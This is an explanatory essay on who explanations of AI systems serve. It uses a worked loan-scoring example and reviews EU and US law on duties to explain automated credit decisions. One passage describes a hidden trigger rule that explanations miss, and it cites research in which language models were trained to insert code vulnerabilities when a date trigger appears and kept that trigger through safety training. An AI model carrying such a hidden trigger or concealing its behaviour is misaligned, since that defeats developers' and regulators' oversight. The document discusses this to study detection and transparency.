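# Who is the explanation for? What regulators, developers and affected people need from explanations of AI

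## What an explanation of an AI system is, and who asks for one

An explanation of an AI system is an account of how the system arrives at its outputs, or why it arrived at a particular one. Banks use AI systems to score loan applications, hospitals use them to read scans, and companies use them to write text and software. Each system is built around a model, a calculation that turns inputs into an output. Some models are small enough to write on an index card, but others contain billions of numbers, and even the people who built them cannot say in any detail how they work. A research field called explainable AI, or XAI, developed in response to this difficulty, and lawmakers in Europe and the United States have included duties to explain in their rules on data protection, credit and AI.

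Three parties ask for explanations, and they want different things. Affected people, about whom a bank, hospital or public office makes a decision with the help of an AI system, want to know why the decision was made and what they can do about it. Regulators want to know whether the system is lawful and safe across all its uses. Developers, the organizations that build the model or system, want to know what the model will do in cases nobody has tried, and their safety researchers focus on the worst of these cases. The bank or hospital that uses the system is called the deployer. It usually has to pass an explanation on, and often needs one itself. Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, argued that it makes little sense to ask whether a system is interpretable without specifying to whom.

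### One refused loan

Suppose a lender gives every loan applicant 300 points, adds 40 for each €10,000 of yearly income, subtracts 60 for each missed payment and adds 10 for each year at the same address. Applicants need at least 400 points to pass. An applicant with an income of €30,000, two missed payments and four years at one address gets 300 + 120 − 120 + 40 = 340, so the lender refuses the loan.

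The lender could offer a counterfactual explanation, which states how the input would have had to differ for the output to change. The applicant would have reached 400 with any one of these changes: one fewer missed payment, €15,000 more income, or six more years at the same address. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed this form of explanation in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, as part of the debate over a right to explanation in EU law. In their almost identical example, a loan was refused at an income of £30,000 but would have been granted at £45,000. Their ideal counterfactual changes the input as little as possible, though they add that the smallest change may not be the most helpful one to hear about, since some inputs are much harder to alter than others.

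They also name three things an affected person might want from an explanation: to understand the decision, to contest it, and to get a different result next time. In the loan case, the two explanations serve different aims. "One missed payment fewer" helps the applicant contest the decision if one of the two entries is a clerical error, but it doesn't help them get a different result next time, because nobody can go back and make a payment they missed. The income figure gives the applicant a target but no grounds for complaint.

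A feature attribution, by contrast, divides an output among the inputs, and it needs a baseline for comparison. The baseline could be an average applicant who earns €40,000, has 0.5 missed payments and has spent six years at one address. That applicant scores 490, so the attribution has to account for the 150-point difference between that score and the one being explained.

| Input | Points per unit | Refused applicant | Average applicant | Share of the difference |
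|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, in €10,000s | +40 | 3 | 4 | −40 |
| Missed payments | −60 | 2 | 0.5 | −90 |
| Years at address | +10 | 4 | 6 | −20 |
| Score | | 340 | 490 | −150 |

Each input's share is its weight times the difference between its value and its average, $\phi_i = w_i(x_i - E[x_i])$. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) gives this formula as the special case of its attribution method, SHAP, for models that add up weighted, independent inputs.

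The shares are easy to misread as instructions. Raising this applicant's income to the average would add 40 points, but the resulting score of 380 would still mean a refusal. The shares also depend on who the applicant is compared with, and attributions based on different comparisons can both be correct. Compared with a person who has the same €30,000 income, no missed payments and ten years at one address, and who scores 520, the applicant loses 120 points for missed payments, 60 for the address and none for income.

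US law requires lenders to give a plainer explanation, known as the principal reasons, which is a short list of the factors that counted most against a refused applicant. Under Regulation B, a federal credit rule, the reasons must be specific, and lenders cannot just tell people that they failed to reach a qualifying score. Here the letter would list the missed payments, the income and perhaps the short time at the address, with no arithmetic.

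### A rule that the explanations leave out

The formula could also have a line that raises the score by 200 if the employer field contains a certain word. A programmer may have put it there for testing and forgotten it, or someone may have wanted to help a friend.

The refused applicant's employer field does not contain the word, so the score is still 340, and one fewer missed payment or €15,000 more income would still raise it to 400. The principal reasons still hold, and so does the attribution as long as the word is rare. If one application in 10,000 contains it, the employer field's share is −0.02 points, which any lender would round to zero. Everything the applicant heard is still true, but none of it reveals the rule.

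This is because all of these are local explanations, which explain one output rather than the whole model. With the word in the employer field, the same applicant would have scored 540, and an attribution for that score would assign almost 200 points to that field. But that applicant would have the loan, and people who get loans seldom ask why. Wachter and colleagues proposed giving counterfactuals for both favorable and unfavorable decisions. That would expose the rule if whoever computes the counterfactuals thinks to vary the employer field.

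An explanation is faithful when it correctly reports what produced the output. The lender's explanations meet this definition. A letter that blamed the refusal on the applicant's address alone would not, since the address accounts for only 20 of the 150 points. Weller (2017), in *Challenges for Transparency*, says a faithful explanation should also convey a true understanding "without hiding important details". The lender's explanations fail that stricter test because they omit another true counterfactual, "with a certain word in your employer field, you would have passed". The narrower definition is more useful because it separates wrong explanations from incomplete ones, which need different remedies.

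This lender owns the formula and can read its explanations directly from it. A lender that buys scores from another firm may have to work from outside, resubmitting the application with a higher income, noting the change in the score, and then moving on to the next input. An explanation that a separate method produces after the model has given its output is called a post hoc explanation. Attribution for complex models is usually post hoc. SHAP compares the model's expected output with and without a given input, for every combination of the other inputs, and takes a weighted average of the differences. Three inputs make 8 combinations and thirty make more than a billion, so in practice the software estimates each input's share. Someone working from outside will find the employer rule only if they happen to try the word.

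An inherently interpretable model is simple enough that a person can follow its whole calculation. The lender's formula qualifies, even with the extra line, and anyone who reads all of it will see the 200 points immediately. Lundberg and Lee write that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself," but this doesn't settle who gets to read the model. Tomsett and colleagues note that a lender may worry about applicants gaming a score they understand too well. That worry is justified here, because applicants would type the word if the lender published the formula.

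The refused applicant can correct an error or plan a new application without knowing the rule, but a regulator needs to know it. If the word is the name of a firm that employs mostly men, the score may disadvantage women, and even a large collection of truthful refusal letters would not reveal this. Tomsett and colleagues say that an examiner needs past decisions together with the explanations given at the time, or a system that can regenerate them exactly, and sometimes the chance to run "what-if" cases on the system as it then stood. They note that this can be very expensive for a model that keeps updating.

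The developer may be worse off, because they may not know there is anything to look for. Developers ordinarily check a model with a behavioral test, which judges it only by its outputs and actions. If a developer runs 10,000 old applications through the formula and none contains the word, every score will match the documentation.

Researchers have built real models with a rule of this sort. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the trigger. Hubinger and colleagues planted it on purpose, but safety researchers worry more about behavior that could do serious harm and that the developer did not intend, including behavior the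 model conceals.

### Why nobody can read a large network the way one reads a score

One remedy is to read the model itself. This takes a minute with the lender's formula, which has only a handful of numbers, each with a label. The 60, for example, is the penalty for a missed payment. A large language model is a neural network with billions of numbers, called parameters. Reading a billion of them at one per second would take about 32 years, but the bigger obstacle is that they have no labels.

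A network's parameters have no labels. The lender chose 60 to penalize missed payments, but a network gets its parameters from training, a long series of small automatic adjustments that improve its outputs on examples. Barez and colleagues observe that people specify how models learn but not what they learn. The parameters also don't act separately. In the formula, €10,000 is worth 40 points whatever else is on the application. In a network, the effect of one input generally depends on the others, through many layers of calculation, and two networks can compute identical outputs in quite different ways.

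Some neurons, the units whose activity the parameters shape, respond to one recognizable thing, but many respond to several that seem unrelated. In a lending network, for example, the neuron that is active for missed payments might also be active for a certain street name. Under the leading account, the superposition hypothesis, a network represents $m$ distinct features of the world in internal activity that has only $d$ dimensions, where $m$ is far larger than $d$. The features then have to overlap, and each neuron helps represent many of them. Barez and colleagues still call this a hypothesis, at least for large language models, because neurons with mixed responses can also appear in networks that have more neurons than they need.

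Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the internal representations and computations by which a neural network produces its behavior. If the lender's score came from a network that had learned the employer rule from its training data, a researcher in this field would look for internal activity that appears along with the word, suppress it, and check whether the 200 points disappear. Barez and colleagues consider this intervention essential because activity that merely accompanies the word may have no effect on the score. This intervention also distinguishes the work from feature attribution, which identifies the inputs that mattered but does not examine the calculation between those inputs and the score.

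Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, find that the older XAI community and the mechanistic interpretability community still work mostly separately. Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability of Large Language Models*, nevertheless treat local explanation and mechanistic interpretability as two directions within one subject.

### Sorting explanations by audience

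Tomsett and colleagues credit Alexandra Kirsch's 2017 paper *Explain to whom?* with asking earlier who an explanation is for. They also build on Weller, who had listed eight kinds of transparency by purpose and audience. They add a scheme of six roles and apply it to several test cases, including a loan. The firm that builds the scoring system is its creator. Counter staff operate it, senior staff "execute" the decision by setting the policy, and the applicant is the decision-subject. Earlier borrowers whose records went into the training data are data-subjects, who may care more about privacy than about anyone's score. Financial regulators are the examiners.

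Later authors have grouped stakeholders in several different ways. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (2018) identifies four communities (developers, theorists, ethicists and users). It counts both an insurance company's director and its clients as users, which hides the conflict of interest that a refused client would care about most. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025), on the EU's AI Act, follows a 2021 scheme by Langer and colleagues that separates affected parties from users and deployers. Dhar and colleagues go further and match methods to people. They recommend counterfactuals for people affected by a decision and for the professionals and auditors around them, but recommend circuit tracing, a mechanistic technique, only for developers. The standards body ISO (2025) also organized its technical specification on explainability around the objectives of different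 stakeholders.

*Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) objects to sorting audiences by role because roles conflate what people know with what they need. A doctor and a patient are both "consumers" of a diagnostic model's output but can use very different explanations of it. An auditor may want the same fine detail as an engineer without having the engineer's training, and activists may want to run their own test cases. Nearly everyone wants to know whether a model is biased. The objection seems right, but it applies more to sorting people by job title than to sorting them by the questions they ask. A journalist who sends the lender a thousand invented applications is asking the same question as the regulator. *GFGE* (2026) likewise distinguishes audiences by their questions about the same system, and warns that neither a transparent model nor a plausible post hoc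 account automatically meets the recipient's needs.

Meeting one need can get in the way of another. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) notes that the formality and accountability regulators and auditors look for may conflict with the simplicity end-users want. An explanation may also serve the party that gives it. Weller separates the audience of an explanation from its beneficiary, and cites a 1978 experiment by Langer and colleagues (a different Langer) in which researchers tried to jump the line at a library copying machine. With no reason given, 60% of attempts succeeded. "Because I'm in a rush" raised that to 94%, but "because I have to make copies", which added no information, got 93%. The stakes at a copier are much lower than in a loan decision, but a company that wants satisfied customers more than informed ones could similarly give them explanations that tell them nothing.

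*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019) found through interviews with organizations that engineers and data scientists were the main users of local explanations, and that they used them to check models before release. The people affected by the decisions mostly did not see these explanations.

More recent evidence supports this. Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, surveyed 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build it and 56 who make or advise on policy. The groups largely agreed on what transparency is for, and all three ranked protecting privacy among their top two goals. Yet 53% of builders and 49% of policymakers said that current practice fits their needs very well, compared with 28% of users. Only 29% of users knew of system cards, the documents in which developers describe a system and its risks, compared with 73% of builders.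 The study measured what people believed was available to them, so part of the gap may come from builders knowing where to look. The team also recruited many of the policymakers through personal contacts. The users surveyed had chosen their tools, unlike a refused borrower, who has not chosen the lender's model and has no settings page to consult.

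## The case that people are owed reasons they can challenge: EU law

An applicant who can't find out why a lender refused a loan has trouble using any other right. Suppose one of the two missed payments in the lender's file belongs to somebody else with the same name. EU law entitles the applicant to have the entry corrected, but the applicant has no reason to look for the error until the lender names missed payments as the problem. An applicant who doesn't know the grounds for the refusal also can't dispute them in an appeal, and can only repeat the application.

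On the rights view, institutions that make serious decisions about people owe them reasons. *The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) bases this duty on an interest in "informed self-advocacy", the ability to represent one's own interests to institutions that one cannot easily avoid. The argument holds even when a decision is correct, since a borrower whom a lender rightly refuses still has to plan around the lender's rule. Loan officers also make mistakes and give misleading reasons, but a court can question them, which it cannot do with a score.

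Discrimination is harder to prove than a clerical error, since a single refusal looks the same whether or not it is part of a pattern. Courts faced this problem long before AI. In the 1989 *Danfoss* case, a Danish union challenged a pay system whose criteria employees could not see. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, held that if a pay system is wholly opaque and a woman shows that women earn less on average across a relatively large number of employees, the employer must prove that the system does not discriminate. The court did not order the employer to explain the system, but shifting the burden of proof gave the employer a strong motive to explain it. Women disadvantaged by the hidden employer rule in the loan example would have needed similar figures on other applicants, which refused borrowers rarely have.

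### The dispute over the GDPR

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organization that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) lets people request "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, as well as information about their significance and expected consequences.

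Neither article contains the word "explanation", but recital 71 lists "an explanation of the decision reached" among the safeguards a person should have. Recitals are the numbered remarks before an EU law's articles. They guide how the law is interpreted but are not legally binding.

Goodman and Flaxman (2016), in *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"*, wrote that the GDPR would effectively create a right to explanation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) disagreed in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*. They pointed out that the European Parliament's draft had put the explanation in a binding article, but the final text kept it only in a non-binding recital. They also argued that Articles 13 and 14 require organizations to give people "meaningful information" around the time they obtain their data,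 before any decision exists, so that information can only describe how the system works in general. The same words in Article 15 should then mean the same thing. On this reading, a refused loan applicant may learn that the lender counts income, missed payments and years at an address, but has no right to hear that missed payments were the reason for the refusal.

Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, replied that information is meaningful only if it lets a person exercise their rights, including the right to contest the decision. They also doubted that one can separate an explanation of the system from an explanation of the decision. The lender's formula supports them, since anyone with the points table and their own file can calculate the 340. Their point is weaker for a large network, where a general description of the model does little to explain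 one result.

Edwards and Veale (2017) thought both sides were arguing over the wrong remedy. In *Slave to the Algorithm?* they warned of a "transparency fallacy": most people have neither the time nor the expertise to use an explanation, and individual complaints are a poor way to find faults that affect whole groups. They preferred other tools in the GDPR, such as impact assessments and certification, which don't depend on affected people noticing that something is wrong.

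Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, whose counterfactuals appeared in the loan example, offered a way around the dispute. They did not think the GDPR required companies to explain individual decisions, but they argued that a company could give counterfactuals without revealing its model. Companies had been citing trade secrets and technical complexity as reasons to explain very little, and a counterfactual such as "with €15,000 more income you would have passed" avoids both objections.

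### Who decides when a bureau supplies the score

The first big case was about who has to answer for the decision. SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit bureau, says it holds data on about 68 million people, nearly the whole adult population, according to *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report from vzbv, the German federation of consumer organizations. SCHUFA estimates how likely a person is to pay by comparing their record with those of groups that had similar records in the past, and sells the estimate to banks and shops.

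A bank refused a loan to a person known in the court papers as OQ after SCHUFA supplied an unfavorable credit score. OQ asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score and weighted the factors. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports that SCHUFA sent standard information about the types of data it uses and withheld the rest as confidential. In June 2020, the data protection commissioner of Hesse, the state where SCHUFA is based, found that this was enough.

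SCHUFA also argued that it only prepared a number and that the bank made the decision. Had the court accepted this, SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score to the refused borrower, although it was the only one of the two companies that could.

The CJEU rejected the argument in December 2023. The case note *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen (CJEU)* explains that an insufficient score led the bank to refuse the loan in almost all cases, so if the law treated the score as mere preparation, Article 22's safeguards would not cover the step that settled the outcome. The court therefore held that producing a score is an automated decision when the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it. This made the bureau answerable under Article 22 and meant that Article 15(1)(h) could apply to it too. A German court has since ruled that SCHUFA must explain OQ's score. IHK Saarland's *Newsletter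 Datenschutz* (2026), from a regional chamber of commerce, reports that the Hessian commissioner must now use its supervisory powers to ensure that SCHUFA does so.

Austria's data protection authority has applied the same reasoning to both a credit bureau and the company that used its score. According to datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*, an energy supplier confirmed a customer's online application, then rejected it within about a minute based on a risk score from the bureau KSV1870. The authority reconstructed the process and found that no human was involved. It held that the bureau's scoring and the supplier's screening both came under Article 22, and that both companies had breached their transparency duties.

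### A phone contract for €10 a month

The CJEU still had to say what an explanation must contain. In the next case, a mobile phone operator had refused an Austrian woman, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as not creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain, the company claimed trade secrecy, and in October 2019 a federal court found for CK. By then the company had sent her a score that showed *very good* credit standing and had told her little more than that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting".

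After CK won, she received no further information, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had already done enough. CK sued again. The Vienna court appointed an expert, who said that the company should disclose the data it had used about CK, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data are assigned the same value. The expert also said that the company should provide a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check all this. The Vienna court asked the CJEU whether the law required this much disclosure.

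In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU concluded that Article 15(1)(h) contains "a genuine right to an explanation", covering both how the mechanism works and the result for the person concerned. The judges began with the article's wording, which differs between languages. The information must be "useful" in the Dutch version and "relevant" in the Romanian, while the Spanish and Polish versions stress its importance. The judges treated these meanings as complementary. They then noted that Article 12, which requires information to be concise, intelligible and easily accessible, also applies to automated decisions. Finally, they considered the purpose of Article 15(1)(h) and found that people cannot make proper use of their right to contest a decision if they cannot understand the reasons for it.

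So Selbst and Powles had read the law correctly on the main point. The court did not separate an explanation of the system from an explanation of the decision, and it used the purpose of the information to decide what counts as meaningful.

A company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step does not meet this duty, because neither is concise or intelligible. The affected person must be able to understand which of their data the company used. The CJEU's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used". The court suggested that, for a credit profile, it could be enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. This is essentially the counterfactual explanation that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell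 had proposed, but the court left the Vienna judges to decide whether it would suffice for CK.

The duty to identify the data could reveal more than a counterfactual does. In the loan example, a letter could truthfully say only that one fewer missed payment would have changed the result. But the formula also checks every applicant's employer field for the special word, so a list of the data it used should include the employer. An applicant might then reasonably ask why the lender uses that information.

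The word "actually" means the explanation must be faithful. The first explanation CK received pointed to a good credit rating, but the operator had refused her because of a bad one, so the CJEU said the company would have to explain the difference if the Vienna court confirmed it. The CJEU did not say that CK must receive everything she needs to check the explanation herself. She can see and correct her personal data, but the authorities are largely responsible for verifying how the company used it.

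The CJEU also ruled that a company must give the material to the data protection authority or a court if it considers part of the explanation a trade secret or would have to reveal other people's data. The authority or court then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the affected person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret, and the CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow this. A company that gives a plausible but false explanation and claims no secret doesn't trigger this procedure. The authority would then have to use its general power to demand information, which it will probably do only if someone complains.

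### SCHUFA's weightings in 2026

Germany's Federal Court of Justice considered the question of weightings in four cases it decided on October 21, 2026. *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes one of the claimants, who received a letter from SCHUFA in October 2023 with a table of the scores it had sent to businesses over the previous year. In the scores sent to one bank, the estimated probability that he would meet his obligations ranged from 2.13% to 22.43%, and the letter did not explain why. A higher court in Dresden had ordered SCHUFA to disclose, among other things, how it weighted the data.

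SCHUFA won all four appeals, and the cases went back to Dresden, but the court's reasoning was much less favorable to the company than the result. Rijo (2026), in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*, reports that where a score was decisive, SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data, such as past defaults, recent credit applications and length of credit history, and how it weighed these ratings against each other. SCHUFA cannot refuse simply by calling its method a business secret. In 2014, under the law that preceded the GDPR, the same court had treated a credit bureau's weightings as a business secret.

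However, the court held that SCHUFA owes the fuller explanation only if a score was decisive for a decision with significant effects, such as a refused contract. The claimant has to show this, but the judges made the proof easier because a refused customer can't see how the bank made its decision. *SCHUFA-Urteil* (Nicolas, 2026) summarizes the court's announcement: at first, the claimant need only show that SCHUFA sent a score to a company and that an unfavorable decision followed soon after. Courts will then presume that the score was the reason. Rijo notes that the judges named six higher regional courts that had demanded too much proof from consumers. The judges also doubted whether the GDPR's right to an explanation covers the "base score", which SCHUFA calculates only for consumers themselves and which no bank uses to refuse anyone.

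Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* ("Transparency only when it hurts"), welcomes the easier proof but calls the overall direction fatal. People can now look into the calculation only after the loan has been refused or the apartment has gone to someone else, and Hubrig argues that citizens should be able to question such systems *before* the systems exclude them. The strength of this objection depends on what the explanation is for. If its purpose is to let people contest a decision, as the CJEU held, it makes sense to provide it only after the decision. People can also request a copy of their data and correct it at any time. But someone who suspects that SCHUFA gives too much weight to frequent moves has to apply for something and be rejected before they can find out.

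Nicolas reports that SCHUFA's 2023 letters fall short wherever the right applies, but that the Dresden court must still decide how detailed the explanation has to be. "Defaults counted most, then recent credit applications" would be an explanation of weightings, and so would the points column of the lender's table, but only the points column would let a claimant recalculate the score.

An Austrian ruling sets another limit. PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR, Austrian court rules* (2026) reports that Austria's Supreme Administrative Court does not regard the general statistics a credit bureau feeds into its algorithm as personal data in themselves. A person therefore cannot demand these statistics as part of their own file. To get them, the person would probably have to argue that the explanation makes no sense without them.

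SCHUFA has since introduced a new score with twelve published criteria. Germany also has a new rule on scoring, section 37a of its federal data protection law, which took effect on November 20, 2026. In February, the industry association Bitkom (2026) complained that the draft failed to provide the legal certainty it promised, and criticized in particular its ban on using address data, which had no exceptions. Such a ban protects people who would never think to ask for an explanation, which is close to what Edwards and Veale had in mind.

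### Three duties to explain

The GDPR's duty has a gap, since Article 22 covers only decisions based *solely* on automated processing. A bank could argue that it owes no explanation because an employee looks at each score before sending the refusal. The SCHUFA judgment narrows this gap where a credit bureau's score in effect determines the decision, and two newer laws go further. Article 18(8) of the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which has applied since November 20, 2026, covers any assessment of a consumer's creditworthiness that *involves* automated processing of personal data. Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of" the output of a high-risk system.

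| | What triggers the duty | Who must explain | What they must explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | A decision based solely on automated processing, with legal or similarly significant effects | The controller (the organization that determines why and how to process the data), which may be a credit bureau | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data, and the significance and envisaged consequences |
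| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | A creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data | The creditor | The assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A decision based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, except critical infrastructure, with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights | The deployer | What part the AI system played in reaching the decision, and the decision's main elements |

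Under all three, the affected person has to ask for the explanation. The credit directive helps borrowers most in challenging a decision, because the same paragraph also lets them give the creditor their view and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. But it covers only consumer credit, so it would probably not have helped CK with a phone contract.

The AI Act's list of high-risk uses, Annex III, extends beyond credit to hiring, marking exams and deciding on public benefits. But Article 86 requires less explanation of the model. An employer could describe the role of a screening tool and the main reasons for rejecting a candidate without knowing much about how the tool ranked anyone. The lender's points formula might fall outside the Act altogether, because the recitals exclude systems that only carry out rules written by people, whereas the GDPR applies to automated processing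 however simple it is.

Article 86 is also limited to cases where no other EU law provides the same right, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page. Its main use will therefore be for decisions that don't concern loans and that a person makes with the help of an AI system.

The right's start date is less clear than it should be, because Article 86 doesn't contain one. The AI Act's general start date was August 2, 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the duties for Annex III systems to December 2, 2027. Those duties are in Chapter III, while Article 86 is in Chapter IX, among the remedies, so the more natural reading is that the postponement doesn't affect it and people have the right now. However, a deployer could argue that no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules, which are also in Chapter III,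 take effect. Anyone refused before December 2027 would therefore do better to rely on the GDPR or the credit directive where they can.

In November 2025 the European Commission also proposed changing the GDPR itself. The proposal would reword Article 22 so that a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. It would also let organizations refuse access requests that people make for purposes other than protecting their data. The second change would matter more for explanations, because a bank might use it to refuse a borrower who asks for reasons in order to sue.

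### Are these explanations a fiction?

Górski (2026) calls technical explanations of AI decisions a "regulatory fiction", and some of the history above supports this. Dun & Bradstreet sent CK a score that contradicted the refusal it was meant to explain. SCHUFA sent out tables of percentages that a reader could not interpret, and the Hessian commissioner accepted general descriptions. Both companies could say they had provided information, but none of it told the people affected why they had been turned down.

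Better methods don't fully solve the problem. In the loan example, low income counted against the applicant in one correct attribution and was absent from another, depending on the comparison used. None of the three laws specifies which comparison to use, so a lender that doesn't want to discuss income can choose one that leaves it out.

Defenders of the rights view can reply that the law requires less than a full technical account of a model. An applicant needs to know which data the lender used and what would have changed the result, and can test some of the answers. If the lender says that an income of €45,000 would have been enough, and the applicant reapplies with that income and nothing else changed, a second refusal shows that either the explanation was wrong or the rule has changed, and the applicant can demand to know which. CK's case also shows why a duty to explain is worth having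 even when the explanations are bad. The contradiction between her score and her refusal mattered in court only because the company owed her an explanation.

This reply answers Górski's charge better than it answers Edwards and Veale's. CK won in October 2019 and was still in court more than five years later, over a contract worth €10 a month. Very few people will do that, so a company can expect most of its poor explanations to go unchallenged. A ruling such as CK's helps others mainly if regulators enforce it without waiting for the next complaint.

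The CJEU held that the complexity of the operations does not relieve a company of the duty to explain its decisions. A lender that cannot explain its neural network's decisions has to find a way to do so, give a person real authority over them, or use a simpler model. Giving a person authority may not be enough for a consumer loan, since the credit directive requires an explanation whenever the assessment involves automated processing.

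## The case that a lender must name its reasons or drop the model: US credit law

US lenders have faced a version of this choice for half a century. Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) in 1974, at first to stop lenders from discriminating against women, and in 1976 it added a duty to give refused applicants specific reasons. Under Regulation B, a lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must either state its reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. A European borrower, by contrast, has to know that the right to an explanation exists and ask for one.

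The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes Regulation B, explains what counts as a reason in its official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*. The reasons must accurately describe factors the lender considered or scored. The lender may not leave out a principal reason, even one that will puzzle the applicant, such as "age of automobile". If one fact triggers an automatic refusal, the lender must disclose that fact. But it need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" rather than "too short a period of residence". The CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons, though it thinks more than four are unlikely to help.

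The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) requires a disclosure that looks similar. A lender that uses a credit score in a refusal must disclose the score and up to four "key factors" that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of inquiries about the person's credit. These factors explain the score, while the reasons under Regulation B explain the lender's decision, and the two can differ completely. FICO scores, the best-known US credit scores, do not count income, so a person whom a lender refuses for low income won't find that reason among the key factors. A lender therefore cannot satisfy ECOA by listing the key factors. FCRA covers more kinds of decision than ECOA, as the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) notes, because it also binds employers, landlords and insurers who use consumer reports.

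Congress expected lenders to be less inclined to discriminate if they knew they had to explain a refusal. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) traces this reasoning through court rulings and a 1976 Senate report. The senators also wanted applicants to learn how to improve their credit and to be able to correct a lender that had acted on wrong information.

Applicants can spot a mistake from a bare list of factors, but they learn much less from it, since it doesn't show how much income would have been enough. Having to write the list deters a lender most when it would include something unlawful, and does little to deter a lender whose factors all sound innocent.

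### How a lender turns a score into reasons

With a points formula, the lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for a group and reports the factors with the largest shortfalls. Under the CFPB's interpretation, the group can be all applicants or those whose total was at or slightly above the passing score. Suppose that in the loan example, the applicants who barely pass have, on average, an income of €40,000, 1.5 missed payments, four years at their address and a score of 410.

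| Factor | Refused applicant's points | Average of all applicants | Points lost | Average of those who just passed | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 120 | 160 | 40 | 160 | 40 |
| Missed payments | −120 | −30 | 90 | −90 | 30 |
| Years at address | 40 | 60 | 20 | 40 | 0 |

This person lost the most points on missed payments when compared with all applicants, and the letter might also list the address as a reason. If the lender instead compares them with applicants who barely passed, income becomes the main reason and the address drops off the list. Either letter would comply, as would one based on any other method that gives results substantially similar to either. The second comparison seems more useful to someone who plans to reapply, because it shows how they differ from people who got the loan.

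This procedure requires each factor to have its own points. A neural network or a large collection of decision trees doesn't assign these points, but lenders can use feature attribution to create them. The lender again picks a comparison group, and software such as SHAP estimates each input's share of the difference. The lender drops the inputs that helped the applicant, adds together the shares of those that describe the same thing, and ranks the results. Each has a prepared phrase, which the industry calls a reason code, and the phrases for the top few go into the letter.

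Some of these steps involve choices that can change the letter. If five measures of card debt each lower an applicant's score by 15 points and missed payments lower it by 50, card debt ranks below missed payments unless the lender adds the five measures together.

Inputs that act jointly are harder to deal with. Suppose a network takes off 60 points for an applicant's low income, and another 100 because the applicant has both missed payments and a recent move. With only one of those two, the applicant would have lost none of the 100 points. SHAP averages over the orders in which the inputs can be added. Missed payments are assigned all 100 points in the half of the orders where they come after the move, and none in the other half, so they average 50, as does the move. The letter would therefore list income first, even though a clean payment record would have gained the applicant 100 points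 and a better income only 60. The calculation is correct, but it splits the joint loss according to a convention, and Regulation B does not specify which convention a lender should use. Researchers have also tested how well such tools work on credit models, and the results vary by tool.

### The strict reading of the duty

In 2020 the CFPB stressed how much flexibility the rules gave lenders that use machine learning. Two years later, under new leadership, it took a stricter position in Circular 2022-03. It concluded that ECOA and Regulation B do not permit a lender to use a model so complex that the lender cannot accurately identify the reasons for a refusal, and that a lender's failure to understand its own methods is no defense.

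In a footnote, the CFPB wrote that feature attribution and other post hoc explanations only approximate a model, so lenders must be able to validate their accuracy, "which may not be possible with less interpretable models". The circular made the lender responsible for showing that the reasons were right, without banning complex models or attribution. It did not specify a test. In the joint loss example, a lender could check the attribution against the exact SHAP values and find a perfect match, or check it against the effect of changing each input and find the ranking wrong.

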